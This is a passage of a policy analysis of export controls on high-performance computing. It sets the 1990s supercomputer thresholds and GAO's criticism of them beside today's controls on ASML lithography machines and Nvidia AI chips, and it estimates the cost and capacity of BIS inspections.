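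Computer builders also depend on chipmakers for knowledge. A new processor often differs in small ways from its published specification, and in the 1990s chipmakers told large and established customers about the differences first. Goodman and colleagues reported that almost no developers in countries of concern had such a relationship with an American or European chipmaker. They expected these developers to lag behind American practice by at least several months, and probably by years for the more advanced systems. The information eventually spread, so lacking such a relationship only delayed these developers.

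### Lithography machines

Chipmaking equipment is the strongest case of vendor dependence today. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* reports that each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that China has none. This is because the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the first sale to China in 2019 and no others have followed, not because of limits on servicing.

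Servicing matters for the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of them between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. That is about the number of Cray supercomputers of the main models in use worldwide in the early 1990s. Chinese engineers can use DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each silicon wafer several times, though this costs more and produces more defects.

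ASML may still give these machines basic maintenance. According to Fudzilla, it is not allowed to improve their overlay accuracy or raise their output by more than 1%. Overlay accuracy is how precisely each exposure lines up with the one before. It is a useful thing to restrict because it matters especially to factories that expose the same layer several times. If only ASML's engineers could upgrade the machines, the limit would hold the factories to roughly the performance they bought.

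Engineers from other companies can do some of this work. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes Chinese factories buying wafer stages (the moving platforms that hold the silicon), optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some of the parts come from machines that dealers took apart outside China. These engineers install the parts on site. ASML told reporters that it complies with the law and doesn't support upgrades beyond the legal limits.

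These accounts rely on unnamed sources and don't give the number of machines upgraded or the size of the improvement, but they suggest the upgrades have cut some of the extra cost of repeated exposure. The limits on ASML have probably made performance improvements slower and more expensive, but they haven't stopped them.

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would go much further. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions, and it would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's machines in China. According to IO+, FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that nothing else China needs for its AI industry is as easy to control as DUV lithography. The machines do have features that make control easier. They are few, expensive and hard to move, they need regular maintenance, and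 very few companies make them.

Opponents answer that a ban would lead Chinese companies to learn to manage without ASML. Engineers who can no longer call the manufacturer might take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a strong reason to say this, since it expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China. But Schilling also argues in *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* that a service ban could help China, and the Param computer shows that restrictions can have this effect.

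How well a ban would work depends largely on how soon China could replace what ASML provides. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that Chinese production began this year, but it quotes an analyst who speaks of only "a handful" of machines. According to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, China's leading model still uses German lenses. A supply chain executive told Nikkei that China was nowhere close to self-sufficiency in lithography. A complete ban would therefore probably hurt Chinese factories for some years, but nobody has tried one, and nobody outside the factories knows how many spare parts they have stored.

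Withdrawing ASML's engineers would have drawbacks besides lost sales. The engineers can now see which machines are running and where, and much of that knowledge would go out of date if they left. According to IO+, Chinese decrees from this year also allow severe punishment of a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions, so ASML could be punished in China for obeying American law. An alternative, closer to what Goodman and colleagues proposed for Russia, would be to threaten to withdraw service but continue maintenance as long as customers kept to agreed conditions. This would be a weaker sanction, but it would leave the engineers in place and give Chinese companies less reason to learn to maintain the machines themselves.

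### The repair of restricted AI chips

AI chips depend on their maker much less. In most countries, Nvidia usually replaces a faulty AI processor under a warranty that normally lasts three years. It can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so the owner of a smuggled chip there has to find someone else to fix it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), about a dozen small companies there now offer repairs, mostly for the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

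The owners of one of these companies had repaired Nvidia's video game processors for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024. Their new business handles up to 500 a month and has a test room with space for 256 servers, where staff can reproduce the conditions of a customer's data centre. A second company, which used to rent out processors, says it can repair up to 200 a month. At full capacity, the two would repair about 8,400 chips a year. The work includes testing software, finding faults in memory and circuit boards, and replacing fans and other broken parts.

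The first company charges between 10,000 and 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. At the time, a new server with eight of Nvidia's H20 chips, a less capable model designed to comply with American rules, was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan in China, or more than 125,000 yuan per chip. A repair therefore cost at most about a sixth as much as a legal replacement, and the repaired chip was better suited to training large models than the H20.

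An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without the company's approved hardware, software and support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, because lawmakers were pressing for chips that report their location, and evidence that smuggled chips work well strengthens the case for them. The repairers have the opposite interest because they want customers, and nobody has checked the capacity they claim. But the first company's owners wouldn't have set up a separate business for AI chips if customers had found the repairs useless. They could start so quickly because they had been repairing video game cards, which use similar technology. Those cards sell in huge numbers, so China already had technicians who knew how to repair them. Lithography machines have no comparable mass market in which someone could learn to service them.

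Even if these companies didn't exist, refusing repairs would work slowly as a sanction. Industry sources told reporters that an Nvidia processor generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. A restricted buyer would therefore get at least two years of work out of most diverted chips, and newer models quickly replace older ones in this field. Withholding service would raise the buyer's costs, mainly towards the end of the chip's useful life.

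### Racks and liquid cooling

Nvidia now also sells its chips in complete cabinets. The GB200 NVL72, for example, is liquid-cooled and connects 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one machine, which makes it more like an old Cray than a server with eight chips. The owner has to supply a lot of power to one spot, connect the cooling system and keep it from leaking. A fault in the connections between chips can affect many of them at once.

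Such a system probably restores some dependence, especially during installation, when specialists have to visit the site. But the specialists needn't work for Nvidia. Server manufacturers assemble the cabinets, and other contractors install the power and cooling, so a restricted buyer may be able to hire someone who has no duty to report to the chipmaker. An AI company in China with its own data centres may already employ people who can do much of the work.

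The connections between the chips are likely to be harder to replace, for the same reason that Intel's message-passing chips were the hardest part of the iPSC/860 to acquire. The Chinese repairers described repairing individual processors, memory and circuit boards. This is good evidence that they can keep ordinary servers running, but little evidence of whether they can do the same for a cabinet of 72 connected chips. If they can't repair its connections, a buyer could still use servers with eight chips. Traders in China were already selling such servers with Nvidia's B200 in 2025.

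## How are the factors weighed to decide where control should begin?

Number, price, size, age and dependence on the maker all affect how hard a machine is to control, but an export rule needs a threshold in MTOPS. Until the mid-1990s, American officials set that threshold largely by arguing with companies and each other. The government asked for a study in early 1995, before talks due later that year on the supercomputer agreement with Japan. Goodman and colleagues wanted to give officials a calculation that others could check and repeat every year with new data.

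In one method, a valid control threshold lies between two performance levels. Below the lower bound, control can't work because restricted buyers can get the machines anyway. A threshold above the upper bound would release machines that a restricted country needs for militarily important uses.

### The lower bound

The analyst first identifies the most powerful computer on the world market that nobody can effectively control. The analyst then identifies the most powerful computer that countries of concern can build or already have, excluding single Western machines that run under a safeguards plan. The faster of the two sets the lower bound, since a restricted buyer could use either.

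Goodman and colleagues judged that by 1995 multiprocessor systems from Western workstation makers had overtaken most, if not all, of the computers that restricted countries built. The workstation makers had begun to put many processors into one machine, and the performance of these systems had grown about a hundredfold in three years. Among the restricted countries' machines, China's Galaxy-II, which passed state tests in 1992, ran at 400 million floating-point operations per second, about a quarter of the peak speed of India's Param 8600.

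The researchers weighed number, price and the other factors to choose the most powerful uncontrollable machine. For mid-1995 they chose the Challenge and the CS6400, whose makers knew where the cabinets were but not how many processors each held.

They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995. Their yearly figures were about 4,200 for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, and they expected the bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They didn't base the bound on clusters of workstations, because a cluster is useful for fewer tasks than a single machine of the same theoretical speed.

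### The two-year assumption

These figures depend on an assumption. Goodman and colleagues assume that a new machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, so the lower bound for any year is the performance of the best machine of this kind introduced two years earlier. The 1997 figure came from machines that manufacturers were already introducing in 1995. The researchers had to guess only how hard those machines would be to control by 1997, not how fast they would be.

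A different lag would change the result. The researchers thought that some models might become uncontrollable after only one year, since workstation makers often made 70–90% of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years. With a one-year lag, the lower bound for 1996 would be 7,600 instead of 4,800. With a three-year lag, it would still be 4,800 in 1997. The researchers expected a threshold of 7,000 to last until early 1997 in the one-year case, which is hard to reconcile with their figures, because the lower bound would already have passed 7,000 in 1996.

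Nothing in the study settles which lag is right, because it contains no measurement of how quickly manufacturers lost track of their machines.

### The upper bound

Setting the upper bound requires a list of important military uses and the least computing power that each one needs. The list excludes uses that need less than the lower bound, because controls on hardware can't prevent them. The least demanding use that remains sets the upper bound.

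Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 computing uses in the US Defense Department. They asked engineers what the least powerful computer that would do the job was, and looked up its rating in MTOPS. Engineers found this hard to answer because they usually regard their present computer as barely adequate. The researchers had time to interview only a few teams, so for the rest they relied mainly on databases of what projects were using or expected to need, which could be far more than the minimum. Better programs also reduce the minimum over time, and scientists with poor hardware have the strongest reason to write them. All of this probably made the uses look more demanding than they were.

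Many research and design uses needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The basic tasks in nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, the traditional reasons for controlling supercomputers, also fell below the lower bound. Two groups of uses remained above it. The first, at 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, included the development of acoustic sensors, the processing of radar images, and infrared systems that ships use to find and track targets. The second, at 10,000 to 15,000, included military weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft that process their own images, and the simulation of nuclear explosions. Requirements can rise steeply with detail. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather forecast with a resolution of 120 kilometres, but a tactical forecast at 45 kilometres needed more than 10,000.

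In mid-1995 the gap therefore ran from between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS to about 7,000. The gap narrows as computers improve and the lower bound rises, but it widens again once the lower bound passes the uses at 7,000 to 8,000. Controls can no longer protect those uses, so the upper bound jumps to the next group, at 10,000.

The gap can close in two ways. Uncontrollable machines may become powerful enough for every important use, or they may catch up with the fastest computers on sale. In either case, no valid threshold exists and the policy has no basis. Neither was imminent in 1995, when at least 250 of the installations on a public list of the world's 500 most powerful were above the lower bound.

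### Choosing a threshold within the gap

Regulators still have to choose a point between the bounds, and Goodman and colleagues describe three ways to do it.

A cautious government controls everything it can, so it sets the threshold just above the lower bound. In 1995 that meant 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS. This protects against important uses that nobody has listed, but it would have been only marginally viable in 1995 and out of date soon afterwards. The researchers thought the threshold might still prompt officials to look more closely at a sale.

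A government can instead set the threshold just below the least demanding important use, which in 1995 meant about 7,000 MTOPS. Very few uses needed between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so this choice would have given up almost no useful control. Companies would have gained little at first, because they had sold only a few dozen machines near 7,000 MTOPS worldwide, each for several million dollars. But the researchers expected such machines to cost less than $1 million within one to three years, and the market to be much larger by then.

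Under the third approach, a government also considers lost sales. If many customers want machines in a range with only a few minor military uses, it may raise the threshold past those uses. The ideal threshold is above a range with many customers and below a range with many important uses, but such a threshold may not exist. The researchers didn't put a value on the sales or the uses, but they thought that with a threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, the loss in security would probably outweigh the gain in trade. They thought a threshold between 10,000 and 15,000 would unnecessarily give up control over significant uses.

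They recommended setting the threshold near the lower or upper bound, depending on how cautious the government wanted to be, and reviewing both bounds at least once a year. The lower bound would be easy to update from trade publications and manufacturers' sales estimates. The list of uses would take more work to update but would change more slowly.

### The thresholds of 1996

President Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, and they took effect the following January. The government set several thresholds instead of one, dividing the world's countries into four tiers:

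| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland and Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | For almost any computer, with refusal the normal answer |

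Officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria, including a country's weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States. The thresholds of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS match the levels at which the two groups of military uses began. When the government announced the change, it highlighted the conclusions that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997 and that many American national security uses needed 10,000 or more. The General Accounting Office found that the 1995 study was the only source for both conclusions.

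The threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in tier 3 is harder to explain, because the study had judged machines of twice that power uncontrollable. Officials said that a group from several agencies had picked the figure to be conservative, but they had no minutes or other documents to show how the group chose it. Harold Johnson of the General Accounting Office reported this at a hearing in September 1998, printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

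One can defend the lower figure on other grounds. A government may not want its own companies to supply a weapons laboratory directly, even if the laboratory could buy the same machine from a dealer abroad. The licence requirement then keeps American manufacturers from helping with installation and support. If the study was right, though, the requirement wouldn't keep the computer out of the laboratory for long.

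Reinsch, of the Commerce Department, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the president had adopted the Defense Department's proposal. As he understood the Pentagon's reasoning, the armed forces depended more and more on commercial computers but provided less than 10% of the manufacturers' business, so they needed the manufacturers to earn money abroad and spend it on research. On this view, losing exports also harms security, so the third approach involves more than a choice between safety and profit.

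It is unclear how large that cost was. Johnson's team asked exporters whether they had lost sales because of a newer rule requiring them to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. The exporters replied that nothing had changed. But notifying the government is a lighter burden than applying for a licence, so their answer is weak evidence about the effect of stricter controls.

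### The General Accounting Office's criticism

Besides criticizing the vague cut-offs, the General Accounting Office said the study showed neither that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS had spread beyond control nor that governments and companies lacked the resources to control them. The researchers wrote that the cost of control was no longer tolerable, but did not estimate it. In a companion audit, the General Accounting Office said a realistic assessment would need actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison with alternatives such as different licensing procedures.

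Johnson and a colleague described the study authors' response to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. The authors believed their information and theory were sufficient, but they had no figures for how many machines were in use at each performance level. They also admitted they hadn't met their own definition of "uncontrollable". Reinsch said in their defence that companies had given them much confidential data on sales and competition, which they weren't allowed to publish. This may well be true, but outsiders couldn't check the data, even though the authors had set out to make the method open and repeatable.

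The objection about cost is more serious. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, asked whether a computer could count as uncontrollable simply because government and industry were unwilling to pay for controls. Johnson agreed that one could read the study that way. The lower bound depends on what cost is tolerable, which is partly a judgement about harm, so it can fall when a government comes to fear a particular use more. The method, however, treats the lower bound as a fact about machines and only the upper bound as a fact about their uses.

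Reinsch and Johnson also disagreed about the order of the work. Reinsch said the government had first asked what it could control and then looked at national security. Johnson thought it should have established the danger first, since there is no reason to control a harmless machine. If tolerable cost depends on harm, neither order is enough by itself. An analyst who starts with the machines has to revise the lower bound after studying their uses, and one who starts with the uses still has to find out whether controls can prevent each one.

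### What other countries could do with the machines

The government had also asked Goodman and colleagues to assess how countries of concern could use powerful computers. The General Accounting Office said they discussed only American uses, which is slightly unfair because they included a general indication of several countries' abilities. But they left the proper assessment to policymakers and the intelligence agencies, and said the data for it didn't exist. The upper bound therefore shows what American engineers needed for American projects. A country with different or less ambitious weapons might need much less computing power.

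The auditors found that the government also hadn't made the assessment before it changed the rules. The Defense Department replied that it had considered the risks and that the study was only one of its sources. The department and other agencies showed the auditors a technical feasibility study and a ranking of countries by their general weapons activities, but nothing on how a particular country would use the computers. The National Security Council refused to meet the auditors, so they may have missed a better analysis.

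In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded, according to the General Accounting Office, that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their tests in May 1998 had given them data. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers.

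These findings wouldn't have changed the threshold under the 1995 method, because 4,000 MTOPS was already below the lower bound. They might have justified spending more to monitor sales to India and Pakistan. American companies exported 19 machines above 2,000 MTOPS to India between January 1996 and September 1997, few enough for officials to track each one. An Indian weapons laboratory could still have bought another through a dealer in a third country, where nobody would have connected the sale with India.

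Officials also disagreed about whether a lack of computing power held weapons programmes back at all. In its list of critical technologies, the Defense Department called high-performance computing an "enabling technology" for modern warfare. Reinsch answered that an enabling technology isn't necessarily a choke point, something the work can't go ahead without. He said engineers had built the weapons then in the American arsenal with computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS, and that good test data and manufacturing skill mattered more. The Energy Department's findings partly support him, because they link a computer's value to the test data its owner has. But they also suggest that computers could matter a great deal to a country that already has such data.

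### Foreign suppliers and American machines

The General Accounting Office's best-documented finding was that foreign availability was very limited. American law defines this as a supply from outside the United States that restricted countries can buy freely, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that American controls are ineffective. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries. One German company had sold a few machines above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, but Germany and Japan had export controls similar to the American ones.

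Restricted countries weren't close to supplying themselves either. American officials believed China's Galaxy and Dawning computers had started at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's Param machines reached about 2,000. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS Galaxy, but the officials couldn't confirm it. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. The auditors concluded that tier 3 countries couldn't readily get machines above that level from foreign suppliers without restriction.

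This largely agrees with the 1995 study, although it may seem to refute it. Goodman and colleagues had also found that the restricted countries' own computers lagged behind and that the best machines those countries could easily get were Western. They called those machines uncontrollable because American computers could change hands after sale and owners could expand them. A survey of foreign manufacturers can't show whether either was happening.

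Foreign officials told the General Accounting Office that their governments didn't enforce American re-export rules on American computers sold without a licence. Reinsch's staff had also found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel that offered many computers above 2,000 MTOPS. A middleman could have looked there for computers to resell, though the offers don't prove that a restricted buyer ever got one.

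Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the auditors had probably given the right answer to the wrong question. He also objected to the legal test's requirement of a sufficient quantity, because China might need only four, five or ten machines for much of its weapons work. In March 1998 his department had told Congress that effective controls depended on setting them above foreign availability, but in its reply to the auditors that August it referred to what was "widely available throughout the world", which would include American machines. The change was convenient for a department defending its decision, but the new wording describes the problem better, since a restricted buyer doesn't care who made the computer.

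Foreign availability still affects how strict controls can be. Because there were few foreign rivals in 1998, the United States and its allies could have withheld the largest machines without losing the market to other suppliers. Reinsch predicted that if American companies had to leave a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European manufacturers would compete at the high end within 9 to 12 months. He gave no evidence for that timeline, but rivals were few partly because American companies were free to sell.

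### Testing the forecast against exports

Reinsch argued that the computer market of 1998 was the best evidence for the study, because it had developed as the authors predicted. Export figures from the General Accounting Office allow a rough check. They cover the American computers above 2,000 MTOPS that companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997:

| Performance at export (MTOPS) | Machines exported |
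|---|---|
| 2,000–2,999 | 2,310 |
| 3,000–4,999 | 1,060 |
| 5,000–6,999 | 268 |
| 7,000–9,999 | 157 |
| 10,000 and above | 172 |

Companies said tracking became hard somewhere between about 200 units and several thousand. The 1,060 machines between 3,000 and 5,000 MTOPS are well within that range, which fits the lower bound for 1995. The 157 machines between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS are too few to reach it. Reinsch said that American companies exported roughly half of the computers they made, so the total at this level was perhaps 300, spread over several manufacturers. Judged by number alone, most of these machines were probably still traceable in 1997, so the forecast of 7,600 MTOPS for that year looks too early. It may have been only slightly early, because in September 1998 Reinsch put total sales of machines between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS at a few thousand.

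The table has a weakness, however, because it lists each machine by its performance at export. A computer exported at 2,500 MTOPS might have been a small version of a model that its owner could expand to 7,600. If many of the 2,310 machines in the lowest group could be expanded this way, a restricted buyer had far more ways to reach 7,600 MTOPS than the table suggests, and the forecast was about right. Whether the forecast was right therefore depends more on upgrades than on the number of large machines sold, and nobody had good evidence of how often owners upgraded.

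### Rating machines at their highest attainable performance

To account for upgrades, the 1998 follow-up study proposed reviewing each computer at the highest performance it could reach. All versions of a model would then count as equally powerful, so a threshold would cover either all of them or none.

The General Accounting Office wrote that such changes would make the machines "controllable again", and used this to dispute the 1995 claim that they were uncontrollable. That goes too far, because a new rating doesn't help anyone find a computer that a dealer has resold, and the auditors hadn't evaluated the follow-up study's analysis. The proposal would remove the main uncertainty for a model with a few hundred owners whose addresses the maker knows, and governments could probably control more powerful computing than before. But it would still leave the second-hand market open for a model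 like the Challenge, with thousands of cabinets in use.

The proposal shows that the lower bound depends partly on the rules. A machine that is uncontrollable when rated as shipped may be controllable when rated at its maximum, so an analyst should compare possible rules before concluding that a class of hardware can't be controlled. The 1995 study didn't do this, and its figures are best read as informed estimates for the rules then in force.

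The method held up better under criticism than the figures did. The auditors recommended that the Defense Department find out at what performance levels countries of concern used these computers, how much those uses threatened the United States, and how controllable the machines were. Those answers would supply both of the method's bounds, and the upper bound would finally reflect what the restricted countries needed.

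## How much monitoring can governments and companies afford?

Senator Cochran's question implied that a computer can be uncontrollable partly because nobody will pay to control it. The General Accounting Office told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2000 that controllability depends on the resources that government and industry devote to it. An agency with 65 inspectors abroad might be able to control computers that an agency with a dozen could not.

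### The cost of a year's checks

The yearly cost of tracking a class of hardware is the number of units, or of sites that house them, multiplied by the number of checks each gets per year and the cost per check.

An end-use check by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably costs between roughly $3,000 and $66,000. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, and officers stationed at embassies and consulates made about 88% of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each made about 135 checks in the year. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, testified that the enforcement unit has $122 million for 299 positions, or about $408,000 per position. Dividing $408,000 by 135 gives roughly $3,000 per check, which is probably too low because it leaves out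 the analysts who choose the targets. Dividing the unit's whole budget by 1,840 gives $66,000, which is too high because the unit also runs criminal investigations.

BIS approved roughly 879,000 AI chips for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. If each chip sat in a different office, the way many workstations did in the 1990s, checking them all once a year would cost $2.6 billion, even at $3,000 per visit. That is more than 20 times the budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

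But companies install these chips in data centres by the hundred or the thousand. If every site held at least 750 of them, about the size at which the November 2026 rule on remote access applies, there would be at most about 1,200 sites. Inspecting a data centre takes longer than inspecting an office computer, so suppose a visit costs $20,000. Visiting every site once a year would then cost up to about $24 million, and visiting every quarter would cost up to about $96 million a year.

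Staff numbers also affect how often BIS can visit each site. If each officer makes 135 checks a year, 12 officers could visit every site once a year and have about 400 visits left for all other US exports. With 65 officers, BIS could visit every site each quarter and have nearly 4,000 visits left. Both estimates are optimistic, because this rate gives an officer less than two working days per check, including travel.

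Counting sites saves money only if the inspector also checks the chips inside, though not necessarily all of them. If 500 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, checking 60 positions at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 50 are missing, the chance is 26%, so an owner who removes a few chips at a time will often escape notice. The inspector also learns only that chips are missing, which doesn't make them any easier to find.

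### What a sample of sites reveals

An agency that can't visit every site has to choose some. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites hold diverted hardware, and that inspectors visit 100 sites at random and always recognise diverted hardware when they see it. The chance that they miss all 20 is

900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981 ≈ 12%,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 88%. But each of the 20 sites has only a one-in-ten chance of a visit. On average the inspectors find two, and the other 18 carry on as before.

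A sample of this size is therefore a good way to learn whether diversion is happening, but it would do little to stop it. Inspectors would have to visit half of all the sites to find half of the diverted hardware. If only one site held diverted hardware, 100 visits would have a 10% chance of finding it, and one site may be enough for a weapons laboratory.

Random visits can catch people who break the rules, but they deter people only if the penalty is large. Someone who thinks only about money and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught will break the rules unless the penalty is about ten times the profit.

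Intelligence can greatly improve these odds. Suppose analysts use shipping records and tips to flag 100 suspicious sites, including ten of the 20 diverting sites. Inspectors who visit all the flagged sites find ten diverting sites instead of two, at the same cost. But the other ten then face no risk of inspection, and smugglers who learn what attracts attention will try to avoid it. If the agency instead made 80 visits to flagged sites and 20 random visits to the rest, it would find about eight diverting sites on average, and every site would face some risk of inspection. Over several years, the random visits would also give some idea of how common diversion is, which targeted visits can't do.

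BIS relies on specialists who study shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments, and then notify the officers abroad, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how one well-chosen visit can help an investigation. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, after the department's monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Officials then visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and in 2025 the government opened a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

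Officials also have to be willing to act on what they find. The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026) reports that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, and that a senator accused the Commerce Department of ignoring a classified warning in May 2026. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary had held back to avoid a rift with China, in which case more inspectors would have made no difference.

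### The record after 1996

The four-tier rules of January 1996 reduced the government's licensing work. Licence applications to the Commerce Department for high-performance computers fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. The General Accounting Office cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole decline.

Exporters took over much of the screening and had to work out for themselves whether a sale needed a licence. For sales to tier 3 countries such as China and Russia, that depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. Some industry and government officials told the auditors that companies couldn't always tell, particularly in China, because only the government had the necessary information.

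Seventeen American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. In July 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia, an IBM subsidiary, pleaded guilty to 17 violations of the export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation, which is a small sum for a company of IBM's size.

By then Congress had taken back some of the exporters' discretion. From February 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Government agencies had ten days to object, and if they did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The Commerce Department also had to visit each of these computers after delivery.

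This was far more than officials were used to. Embassy staff had made 20 visits to exported computers in the previous three calendar years, and teams from Washington had made another 19 in 1997. Exports to China alone now called for hundreds of visits a year. Visiting every machine doesn't depend on good intelligence, but it means officials spend as much effort on a bank as on a missile institute.

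Foreign governments also had to let the inspectors in. China refused all such visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. Britain, Germany and France didn't admit American inspectors, but they did the checks themselves and sent the United States the results. An ally's help can make control cheaper, but a hostile government can block an inspection no matter how much money the inspectors have.

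Even a successful visit confirmed only that the computer was where it should be. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told the auditors that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and that the inspectors had no training in computers. An expert could have examined the machine's internal records, but this would have been expensive and intrusive. Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed computer logs, made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for the safeguards, so the company that had sold the machine was mainly responsible for the close supervision that some licences required.

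The government later raised the threshold, which cut the number of sales it had to review. The threshold for advance notice rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, and the next month the president announced a further rise to 12,500. Officials said that computers below the new levels had become too widely available to control. They may have been right, but raising a threshold is also the least expensive way to keep the number of reviews within what the staff can handle.

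### What BIS can pay for now

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for more than twice as much money:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports a budget of $235 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal 2026 and a request for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Both figures cover the whole agency, including licensing and other work besides monitoring.

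The number of officers abroad had already doubled in about a year, but the budget has been unsteady. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million, which senators put at 10.5% of the budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS hasn't drawn up a long-term staffing plan since 2016, which its officials blame on volatile funding. The instability matters because it takes time to train inspectors to recognise AI servers and spot false accounts of them.

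BIS made 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. They covered 73 countries and every kind of controlled product, from firearms to aircraft parts. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, when the United States sent almost 1.8 million exports there, or about one check for every 10,000 exports. This ratio understates enforcement because the total includes goods that raise no concern.

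The inspector general's findings about management are more worrying. Of 642 checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in the bureau's records. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and staff had left the other 76 open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Thirteen Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results were missing from a watch list until the auditors pointed this out. The 23 missed checks concerned goods worth only $1.75 million, so they can't have involved many AI chips. But BIS was wasting some of the few checks it could afford. Its software couldn't alert supervisors to overdue checks, so they had to look up each case by hand. Fixing this would cost much less than hiring hundreds of agents.

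For comparison with this capacity, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Kessler said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

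If companies had shipped all 879,000 chips, and BIS had spent all 1,786 of its post-shipment checks on them, each visit would have had to cover about 490 chips. That many fit easily into one data centre, so checking them all could be feasible. But BIS also has to check the other goods it controls, and these approvals cover only about six months of licences for one country. It would also have to check chips sent elsewhere, including to Malaysia and Singapore, where the United States now sees a high risk of diversion.

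Host governments could take on some of the work, as Britain, Germany and France did in the 1990s. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. An official could then compare the two figures without visiting the site. If a data centre had imported 5,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 1,000, the official could ask it to account for the difference.

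### What companies must do

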